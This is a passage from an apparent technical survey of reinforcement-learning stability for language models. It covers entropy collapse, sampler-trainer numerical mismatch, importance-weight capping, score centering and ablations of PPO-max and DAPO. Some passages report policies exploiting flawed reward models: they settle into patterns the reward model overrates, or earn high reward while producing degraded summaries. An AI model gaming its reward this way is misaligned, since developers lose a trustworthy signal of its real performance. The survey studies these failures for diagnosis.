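Clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy early in training but later became unstable. The larger model gained much more from the covariance methods, perhaps because it had more good answers left to find. KL-Cov kept entropy steadier than Clip-Cov. But Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance, so there is no known target entropy.

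### Five versions of a search agent

Verma tried most of these remedies while training the search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became alike, as did their rewards, and learning stalled. Nothing crashed, and entropy fell much more slowly than it did on SWE-bench.

The second and third versions added an entropy bonus. When it was too small, entropy still collapsed, and when it was too large, the agent produced incoherent text. Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure towards lower entropy changes during training. Cui and colleagues' run with a coefficient of 0.005 is a counterexample, because its entropy stayed steady, although doubling the coefficient made entropy explode. The fourth version used clip-higher, which seemed to work for a few hundred steps before entropy fell again.

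The fifth version added Clip-Cov, with the settings Cui and colleagues had used, and kept the upper limit at 28%. Entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts. Verma first reported that it had settled at 0.73, but by step 750 it was about 0.64 and still falling slowly. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, so the decline in entropy did no obvious harm.

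The published curve interpolates between a few logged values, so the shape of the swings is uncertain. An entropy of 0.64 is more than three times the first version's starting value, so the fifth version did much more than keep entropy from falling. Verma reports that a run without Clip-Cov also kept its entropy up, while its accuracy zigzagged. Clip-Cov may therefore have improved the search agent in some way other than preserving entropy.

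Clip-Cov can't rescue a run that has stopped producing successes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers reached the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the failure, most updates contained neither a group with unequal rewards nor a token that Clip-Cov would have removed, so they did nothing to reverse the decline.

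Changes in behaviour may give an earlier warning than the reward. In four later runs of the search agent, Verma saw the number of turns per question become erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, a threshold based only on these runs.

### What the finished model loses

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF gave much less diverse answers than models trained only on demonstrations, though they coped better with unfamiliar prompts. The loss of diversity may not matter for a factual question, but it matters more for brainstorming, or when a program generates many answers and selects the best.

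For reasoning models, researchers usually measure the loss of diversity by comparing accuracy on one attempt, *pass@1*, with the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, *pass@k*. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@64 is practically 100%. If after training it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three, both figures become 70%. Pass@1 has more than doubled, but pass@64 has fallen because the model can no longer solve three of the problems.

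*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with such a loss. The base model that GRPO trained for AMC23 lost only one of the 40 problems. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks (0.13 to 0.59), so it is a better guide to variety than to average accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* likewise found that KL-Cov solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 92.6% for DAPO, although DAPO did better with a single answer.

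Entropy can also depend on how a model is trained before reinforcement learning. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a model prepared by distillation had five to eight times the entropy of models prepared by supervised training. Before reinforcement learning, it was no better on a single attempt at geometry problems, but with 16 attempts it scored 2.0 and 5.2 points higher than two supervised models. Only the larger difference was statistically clear.

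Jin and colleagues also found that, after GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and its wrong answers. The gap between them narrowed, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. This decline was larger when entropy was lower.

Many researchers infer from the pass@k results that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has. One problem is that a large $k$ gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve a problem within 256 attempts 23% of the time. So some of the abilities that training appears to remove may never have existed. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, the model learned a task it had never solved before, which is direct evidence against a strict version of the claim.

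Cui and colleagues hold that the ceiling is real in runs whose entropy collapses but is not an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. The evidence fits this middle view better than either extreme. Most of it comes from short runs on mathematics with models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the limits of runs like Beam's, which spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

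## Stale samples and mismatched numerics

The policy gradient is an average over answers that the current policy generates, but in most training systems a slightly different model generates them. One program, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts with one copy of the model, the *sampler*. Another, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients with a second copy, the *trainer*. The system regularly updates the sampler with the trainer's weights, but the two rarely give a token exactly the same probability.

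### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap comes from *staleness*, the age of the samples. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe splitting a large batch of rollouts into smaller ones and updating after each as standard practice. They use four, so the last update starts from a policy three updates newer than the one that generated the answers. Asynchronous systems widen the gap by generating answers while the trainer keeps updating. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some coding episodes finish in minutes and others take hours or days, so waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle. If the trainer doesn't wait, a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

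The rest of the gap exists even when the weights are identical. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because 2.5 rounds to 2. The sampler writes one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole answer in parallel, and they often add the same numbers in different orders. Many systems also *quantise* the sampler, storing its weights or intermediate results in 8 or even 4 bits to make it faster.

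Mixture-of-experts models magnify rounding errors. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the top few. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one processes the token. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran about 20 million answer tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B through both the sampler and the trainer. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between sampler and trainer was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with no router. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model. Updates also change routing; Zheng and colleagues found that a single update changed roughly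 10% of the experts the model used for the same answer.

Ordinary software bugs can cause similar symptoms. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists faults from large training runs on Huawei hardware, including errors in copying weights and in mapping tokens to experts. The symptoms include a falling reward and a rising KL divergence, which an engineer could easily blame on the algorithm.

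### How small gaps add up

If the trainer gives every token a probability 1.001 times the sampler's, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000. If each token's ratio were instead randomly 0.1% above or below one, the ratio for the whole answer would typically differ from one by only about 10%.

Real gaps don't cancel that well, because the sampler chooses the tokens. It slightly favours tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, so the gaps in log-probability average out to the KL divergence, not to zero. At 0.0015 per token, the divergence adds up to 15 over 10,000 tokens, so an answer of that length is typically about 3 million times less likely under the trainer than under the sampler. For the dense model, the factor is about 600.

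*Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each answer's gradient by its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. The correction is exact on average but useless for long answers, because most weights are close to zero and a few extremely rare answers must have enormous weights to bring the average to one. Applying the ratio to each token separately avoids multiplying many ratios together, but it corrects only the choice of that token. The text before and after it still follows the sampler's distribution.

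### Drift toward a distorted copy

Reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors, even though supervised training works well on text from a completely different model. To explain this, Marek and Ryabinin consider a case where every answer earns a reward of +1, so there is nothing to learn.

At some point in an answer, let $p_v$ be the trainer's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the sampler's. If the two agree, the expected update is $\sum_v p_v \nabla\log p_v$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. If they differ, the tokens come from $q$ but the gradients still come from $p$, and the expected update becomes

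$$\bar s = \sum_v q_v\nabla\log p_v$$

This is the gradient of $\sum_v q_v\log p_v$, a sum that is largest when $p = q$, so the update moves the trainer toward the sampler. This would be harmless if the sampler were fixed, because the trainer would match it and stop. But the sampler is a distorted copy of the trainer, and the next refresh applies the distortion again to the updated trainer.

Suppose there are only two tokens and the trainer gives each a 50% probability. The sampler's rounding always adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the first token, so at first it picks that token 52.5% of the time. If the log-odds is the only parameter, each update raises it by the learning rate times $q - p$, where $q$ and $p$ are the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the first token. Without refreshes, the trainer's probability would level off at 52.5%. With a learning rate of 1 and a refresh after every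 update, it reaches 60% after 17 updates, 90% after 137 and 99% after about 1,130, even though the reward never favoured the first token.

For any reward $R$, the expected update at a given point splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $s$ is $\nabla\log p$ for the sampled token. The drift depends on the average reward alone, so only the second part depends on which tokens led to which rewards.

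Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift without removing it. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, with a 90% chance of success after half of its partial answers and a 10% chance after the other half. With rewards of 1 and 0, these chances multiply $\bar s$. Subtracting the average of 0.5 changes them to +0.4 and −0.4, which lowers their mean square from 0.41 to 0.16. The trainer now moves towards the sampler after promising beginnings and away from it after unpromising ones. These movements cancel only if the distortion is the same in both cases.

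Marek and Ryabinin note that a value model that correctly predicted 90% and 10% would remove the drift on average. PPO may therefore have an advantage over GRPO here, but not if its value model's predictions barely change within each answer.

Marek and Ryabinin tested the explanation by slightly altering the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. When they never refreshed the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they kept refreshing it, those rewards were the least stable and group-centred rewards the most stable. This fits the drift account, because all-positive rewards always pull the trainer towards the sampler. Negative rewards on old answers do harm because they can push a token's log-probability down without limit, whereas a refreshed sampler soon stops producing the token.

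### Capping the weights

Most corrections keep the importance weights but limit them, accepting some bias in return for less variance:

| Method | Weight on a token's gradient | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights for whole answers | product of all the token ratios | extreme variance |
| Exact weights for tokens | the token's own ratio | high variance, and bias from the surrounding text |
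| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | the token's ratio, up to a cap | further bias wherever the cap applies |
| Masked importance sampling (MIS) | the token's ratio, or zero outside a range | further bias, and lost tokens |
| GSPO | average ratio for the answer, or zero outside a narrow range | bias, and many lost answers |
| CISPO | the token's ratio, up to a cap | much the same bias as TIS, and no point at which updates stop |

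Some versions of MIS apply the range to the whole answer. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS stabilises training even with a heavily quantised sampler. However, a fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio of the trainer's probability $p$ to the sampler's as

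$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. If the trainer's odds are five times the sampler's, the ratio is 4.6 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.4 for one with $p = 0.9$. A cap of 2 changes the first weight and ignores the second, although the two programs disagree equally about both tokens. The bias therefore falls mainly on unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is, so they use a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$ instead. At $\lambda = 1$, that is 1.9 for the first token and 1.1 for the second.

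Their measurements also show why some cap is necessary. On a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, their bound on the variance with exact token weights was more than 20 times the bound without weights. In tests on three such models, the adjusted cap gave the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks. The cap needed a minimum width, because for very likely tokens it came so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities triggered it. Without that minimum, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

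### GSPO and CISPO

Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's token ratios are a misuse of importance sampling, because each ratio rests on a single sampled token. This overstates the problem. A single sample makes the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it, and the batch averages over many samples. Their more practical complaint is that the ratios fluctuate wildly in mixture-of-experts models as the routing changes. GSPO replaces them with one ratio for the whole answer $y$, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

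$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If every token's ratio is 1.001, $s$ is also 1.001, whatever the answer's length. Zheng and colleagues clip $s$ at 0.9997 and 1.0004, which is much tighter than PPO's per-token limits. But over 10,000 tokens, these limits still allow the whole answer's probability to change by a factor of anywhere from 0.05 to 55. Over 1,000 tokens, the range is only 0.74 to 1.49.

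On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO learned faster than GRPO and stayed stable, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO needed a routing fix to train the model properly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) challenges the explanation for GSPO's success. It removes GSPO's weights but keeps its clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlap. This is expected with limits like those above, since any weight inside the clipping range is within 0.04% of one. GSPO probably works because it discards answers whose probability has changed too much.

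Zheng and colleagues also suggest that GSPO tolerates numerical mismatch well enough to use the old probabilities directly from the sampler, which would save a pass through the trainer. Ma and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on this. A KL divergence of 0.0015 per token puts the typical ratio at 0.9985 before any update, which is below GSPO's lower limit. GSPO would then ignore most of the wrong answers, because the lower limit removes the gradient of answers with a negative advantage. Wider limits might solve this but would also permit larger changes to the policy.

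CISPO treats each token's capped ratio as a constant. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of CISPO in NeMo RL* explains that the cap therefore limits a token's weight without removing its gradient. This helps rare but useful tokens, which soon reach PPO's upper limit. The drawback is that a token's probability can keep moving after its ratio reaches the cap. Marek and Ryabinin treat CISPO and TIS as the same rule in their comparison.

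### Making the two programs agree

These weights don't make the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to relying on them. Many implementations need an extra pass through the model, which the paper's au­thors estimate adds about 25% to training compute. Training with the weights also optimises the model as the trainer computes it, although users will get the sampler's version.

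Qi and colleagues' own fix is to switch from BF16, the usual 16-bit format, to the older FP16. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range of numbers and 7 for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so its next number is 1.00098. Pretraining benefits from the wider range, but Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs it less, because pretraining has already settled the typical size of the numbers in the network. FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero, so standard software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards.

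Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found that the two programs' probabilities agreed much more closely in FP16. Just generating answers in FP16 made little difference to test scores, so the benefit has to come from the agreement. They report more stable training and better results across several algorithms and model families. But FP16 can't help with stale samples, and Marek and Ryabinin note that it doesn't entirely remove numerical differences.

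The numerical differences between sampler and trainer can be removed. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates reinforcement learning on Qwen3 1.7B in which the two agree to the last bit. This requires code that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. According to Marek and Ryabinin, such code takes a lot of engineering and uses the hardware less efficiently.

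For mixture-of-experts models, *routing replay* removes the largest differences. In Ma and colleagues' version, the sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight to give each chosen expert, so the router continues to learn. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer, while slowing training by 3.45%. In one comparison on four mathematics benchmarks, plain GRPO peaked at 48.8% and collapsed at step 120, while GSPO reached 66.8% without collapsing. Ma and colleagues report that replay also prevented collapse and did better than GSPO and TIS. The fix that Zheng and colleagues had used with GRPO repeats the old policy's routing after an update, so it addresses changes between updates rather than differences between the sampler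 and the trainer.

Other teams report mixed results with replay. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train a large model with 8-bit numbers in both programs. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by 38%, but rewards followed the same course with and without it. The slowdown depended heavily on the software, with replay adding 32% to the time per step in one system and 1.9% in another. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may do little for asynchronous training, where many other differences remain.

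### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin leave the mismatch in place and subtract the drift it causes. Their method is called *score centering* because statisticians call $\nabla\log p$ the score. At each position, it replaces the sampled token's gradient $s$ with $s - \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ under the sampler $q$. A constant reward then produces no update on average, and the expected update for any other reward is $\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)$. The correction doesn't depend on which token was sampled, so it can't produce the extreme weights that importance sampling does.

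Calculating $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled to the right total. The approximation made no visible difference in their tests, and training time was within 1% of usual.

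They compared the corrections using a plain policy gradient with group-centred rewards, eight answers per prompt and one update per batch. The small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on Countdown with answers of up to 512 tokens and three runs per method. The large model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, trained on mathematics with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and one to five runs per method. They did not use routing replay.

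| Model | Sampler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | random offset added to the weights | with the largest offset, only runs with score centering stayed stable; TIS collapsed around step 40 |
| 0.6B | 8-bit integers | score centering best, alone or combined with TIS or MIS |
| 0.6B | refreshed only every 64 updates | score centering best when combined with TIS or MIS |
| 30B | 8-bit floating point | stable without any correction, at 58% accuracy |
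| 30B | same, with a 4-bit cache | score centering 52%, TIS 51%; no correction collapsed within 200 steps |
| 30B | 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | score centering 30%, TIS 12%, all others below 5% |

The cache holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens of an answer. Smaller offsets delayed the collapses on the small model. Training using TIS collapsed at about step 180 with the middle offset and did not collapse with the smallest, as expected from a bias that accumulates.

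The results strongly support drift as the cause of these collapses, because removing it stabilised training without importance weights. They are weaker evidence for adopting the method in an ordinary run. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch unusually severe because milder settings showed no clear difference between the best methods in the time available. They expect a mild mismatch to cause the same trouble over a longer run, but did not test this. The large model's accuracies were also measured on answers the quantised sampler gave during training, so the drop from 58% to 30% may partly reflect a worse sampler instead of worse learning.

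### What centering leaves uncorrected

With score centering, the policy still learns from what happened after the sampler's tokens, and a newer policy might have continued differently. Subtracting $\bar s$ can't correct for this. Suppose an agent in a survival game can collect wood. If the old policy never builds anything, collecting wood looks worthless, even though the current policy could use it.

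In *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026), Bai, Ye and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the trainer close to the sampler. It works like the penalty against the reference model with frequent resets, because its target changes each time the sampler is refreshed. They also estimate $\bar s$ by drawing extra tokens from the sampler at each position, because this gave better final scores than using the 128 most likely tokens in all their comparisons. Marek and Ryabinin found no such difference between their approximation and the exact calculation, but they used much shorter answers.

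When the sampler was refreshed every 64 updates, the penalty changed final mathematics accuracy by less than one point for a dense 8-billion-parameter model. The penalty had a much larger effect on agents. On Crafter, a survival game, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.2 with score centering, TIS and the penalty, 3.3 without the penalty, and 9.3 with a method that combines importance weights with PPO's clip. On BabyAI, a navigation task, the full combination scored 18.1%, score centering alone scored under 2%, and the PPO-style method scored 1.8%. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the full combination tied with the PPO-style method at 74.8%, although Bai and colleagues describe their method as the best on all six agent tasks.

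The results on software repair are harder to interpret. Here generation and training ran fully asynchronously, with one run per setting. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved:

| Method | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Learning rate $2\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token weights | 57.1% | 0.4% |
| TIS | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Score centering | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Score centering and TIS | 59.1% | 36.0% |
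| Score centering and penalty | 61.1% | 47.9% |
| Score centering, TIS and penalty | 54.8% | 54.5% |

The penalty helped most at the higher learning rate, where the policies moved further apart. But plain TIS also stayed stable at that rate, and no method there matched the best results at the lower rate. Halving the learning rate looks like a sensible first step when an asynchronous run is unstable.

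### Objective-level hacking

Drift explains how a fixed distortion can ruin a policy, but in mixture-of-experts models the distortion often grows during training, even when the system copies the weights at every step. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this growth to distortions in how much each token counts. The paper calls this objective-level hacking by analogy with reward hacking, but it can happen even when the answer check is sound.

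Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the objective and $\rho$ its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. Averaging over the sampler's tokens is the same as averaging over the trainer's with a weight of $1/\rho$, and this weight averages one. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler}}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trainer}}[X/\rho] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trainer}}[X] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{trainer}}(X,\,1/\rho)$$

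The last term is an unintended addition to the objective, and training maximises it along with the rest. Any rule that weights tokens unequally has a similar effect, including PPO's clip, which sets some weights to zero.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, with 128 problems per step, 16 answers per problem and four updates per batch. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of $\rho$. TIS slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. GSPO, which clips whole answers, avoided the abnormal growth, while clipping tokens more tightly made the mismatch grow faster. Entropy is unlikely to explain why tighter clipping had this effect. A looser upper limit usually raises entropy, which should increase the measured mismatch because $\rho$ varies more for unlikely tokens.

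The most informative experiment started from a stable GSPO run and deliberately distorted the token weights. Multiplying the weights of tokens with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3 made the mismatch grow again, faster for larger multipliers, and performance declined irreversibly. Reducing the weights of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Multiplying every token's weight by independent random noise that averaged one did not, so the growth seems to be caused by systematic distortion rather than noise.

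In a dense 7-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rose only about 2%, from 0.01059 to 0.01081, while the mixture-of-experts model's rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 over the same number of updates. The models and training data also differed, so routing may not explain the whole difference.

Dong and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, found that going back to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent another collapse. They describe a feedback loop in which distorted weights increase the mismatch, which then distorts the weights further. Going back to an earlier checkpoint restores the policy but does not remove the cause of the distortion, so engineers also have to change the set-up.

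### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts overlap. With matching policies, the expected update is $\mathrm{Cov}_p(R, s)$, because $s$ averages zero under $p$. The error from sampling with $q$ instead is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] - \mathbb{E}_p[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s + \big[\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s) - \mathrm{Cov}_p(R,s)\big]$$

Dong and colleagues' unintended term covers this whole error. Marek and Ryabinin's drift is the first part, and score centering removes only that part.

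The calculation with a constant reward also explains the deliberate distortions, even if sampler and trainer agree perfectly. Suppose a token's weight is $\delta$ if its probability is below 10%, and 1 otherwise. The expected update for a reward of +1 is then

$$\sum_v w_v\,p_v\nabla\log p_v = \sum_v w_v\nabla p_v = (\delta-1)\,\nabla P_{\text{unlikely}}$$

where $w_v$ is the weight and $P_{\text{unlikely}}$ is the total probability of the unlikely tokens. Tripling their weight pushes the policy towards them wherever the expected advantage is positive, and away from them where it is negative. Independent noise with an average of one contributes nothing, as in the experiment.

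The accounts still differ in what they explain. Drift has a known direction, towards the sampler, and Marek and Ryabinin produced collapses while keeping the offset in the sampler's weights fixed. Dong and colleagues explain how clipping and reweighting can do harm, but their evidence that maximising the extra term drives the two programs apart comes from experiments, not from their formula. One could test this link by repeating the run with distorted weights while subtracting the average weighted score, as Marek and Ryabinin already do when they combine score centering with TIS. If the mismatch stopped growing, a generalised form of drift would explain both sets of results; otherwise, the change in the covariance would be the more likely cause.

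## Which stabilising changes hold up in tests

A training recipe combines many of the changes described so far, and a change that stabilises one recipe may do nothing for another. Engineers choose between recipes using *ablations*, experiments that add or remove one change and keep everything else the same.

### How plain PPO failed, and what PPO-max added

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind GSPO, ran an early set of language-model ablations in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model against a learned reward model, using 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

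With plain PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but ratings from human and GPT-4 judges did not improve to match. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. When the reward stopped matching the judges' ratings, the KL divergence from the starting model rose noticeably, the answers got noticeably longer, and their *perplexity* fell noticeably. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens, so a value of 2 means that the policy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

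These curves gave a better warning because they describe the policy's behaviour and don't depend on the reward model, which was wrong by then. But they are hard to interpret, because length and perplexity moved in the same direction early in every run, including the stable ones, and Zheng and colleagues give no threshold for stopping training.

They then tried the known remedies, mostly one at a time:

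| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | same failure as plain PPO |
| Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range | stable for a while, but the warning curves kept climbing |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | similar, and harder to tune |
| KL penalty of 0.05 on every token | stable in long runs |
| Entropy bonus | worked with the right settings; a 10% change in one threshold made runs fail |
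| KL penalty, with probability ratios measured against the reference model | more stable still, but a worse final policy |
| Other limits for PPO's clip | little effect |
| Clipping large gradients | little effect |
| Training the critic before the policy | steadier training |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | severe loss of language ability |

The PPO-max recipe normalises and clips the rewards, adds a KL penalty, and pretrains a critic copied from the reward model. It also clips gradients and the critic's loss, keeps only a small store of past samples, and mixes in ordinary next-word training. It ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts about harmlessness, human raters preferred the trained model's answers in 62% of comparisons and the starting model's in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

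These ratings compare PPO-max with the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show that PPO-max beats plain PPO with a KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues also stopped many of the comparison runs early and judged them mostly by their training curves. The KL penalty is the best-supported part of PPO-max. Anthropic had earlier found no significant effect from such a penalty, but it used a coefficient of 0.001, fifty times smaller than the one in PPO-max.

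### Details in the code

Some failures blamed on an algorithm come from the code that implements it. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size, and list more than 20 details that a programmer has to get right.

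*Dropout* switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. A difference of 0.2 in log-probability makes the probability ratio 1.22, so PPO's clip can remove a token's gradient before the policy has changed. Dropout also makes the estimate of the KL divergence unreliable.

Another change is to pad short answers to a common length with a different marker from the one that ends an answer. Many programs use the same marker for both and ignore all padding during supervised training, so the model never learns to stop.

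The end marker also matters because the reward model is trained only on its output at that position. In one summary ending "leave me alone?", the output was −3.93 at the word "me" and 0.65 at the end marker. Huang and colleagues therefore gave unfinished answers the usual fixed reward of −1. This penalty has to be lower than the scores of ordinary answers. The largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two sample summaries from the smallest model before PPO, and with scores like those a policy would get a higher reward by not finishing.

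Huang and colleagues explained these precautions but did not test each one by removing it. They did test *reward whitening*, which here divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. It led to shorter summaries, which a GPT-3.5 judge chose less often. Among summaries of equal length, whitening made little difference to the judge's choices, so it seems to have changed length but not quality.

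Across four seeds, two of the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had begun to leave out the spaces between words. With the KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs ended with a higher reward after the penalty than the healthy ones. Someone choosing runs by reward would therefore have picked the failed ones, but could have spotted the problem in the KL curve.

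These failures may come from the smallest reward model rather than from PPO. That model agreed with the GPT-3.5 judge on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones, so it may have trained the policy on the wrong preferences.

### Averaging the loss per answer or per token

GRPO combines the losses of all the tokens in a group into one number, and the way it averages them affects the length of the answers. Suppose a group contains one answer of 5 tokens and one of 10. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer first and then over the two answers. DAPO averages over all 15 tokens at once. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant that doesn't depend on the answers, for which the table uses 10 tokens per answer:

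| Rule | Weight of each token in the 5-token answer | Weight of each token in the 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| DAPO | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.050 | 0.050 |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token in a longer answer gets less weight. In a group of two answers, each token gets a weight of 0.025 if its answer has 20 tokens and 0.0125 if it has 40. If both answers are right and have the same positive advantage, training reinforces each token of the short one twice as strongly. If both are wrong and have the same negative advantage, it discourages each token of the long one only half as strongly. Right answers therefore tend to get shorter and wrong answers longer.

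DAPO's rule gives every token in a group the same weight, but one long answer lowers that weight for the whole group. With answers of 5 and 40 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.022. Dr. GRPO uses a constant instead, which avoids this problem and matches the true policy gradient up to a fixed factor. Under both rules, a long answer contributes more terms to the update than a short one, so a few long answers can dominate the update and add noise.

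GRPO's rule is provably biased, but the bias seems to have little practical effect. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the three rules on mathematics and the number puzzle Countdown, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average scores were 68.0% for GRPO's rule, 67.2% for DAPO's and 66.2% for Dr. GRPO's.

### DAPO's cumulative gains

Per-token averaging is one of several changes that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, added to GRPO one after another. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 32 answers to each:

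| Recipe | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | – |
| + leaving cut-off answers out of the update | 36% | 6 |
| + raising the upper clip limit to 28% | 38% | 2 |
| + penalising answers near the length limit | 41% | 3 |
| + averaging the loss per token | 42% | 1 |
| + resampling empty groups | 50% | 8 |

The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally gets a reward of 1, so a correct answer that is 18,432 tokens long gets 0.5.

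Each gain depends on the changes already in place. Resampling was added last and produced the largest gain, but the gain might have been smaller in a recipe whose entropy had collapsed, or larger without the other changes. The starting point was also weak. DeepSeek had already reached 47% with reinforcement learning on the same base model, so part of the 20-point gain probably comes from restoring details that DeepSeek left out of its report. The team values per-token averaging more for steadier training and healthier growth in answer length than for the one point it added.

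*VL Norm* partly checks DAPO's results on a different task, training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown. Neither of DAPO's two measures for long answers helped, and leaving out cut-off answers led to the longest answers of all. Resampling raised the score from 0.847 to 0.913 and is the only one of DAPO's changes that clearly worked in both papers.

### Changes that depend on the model and the data

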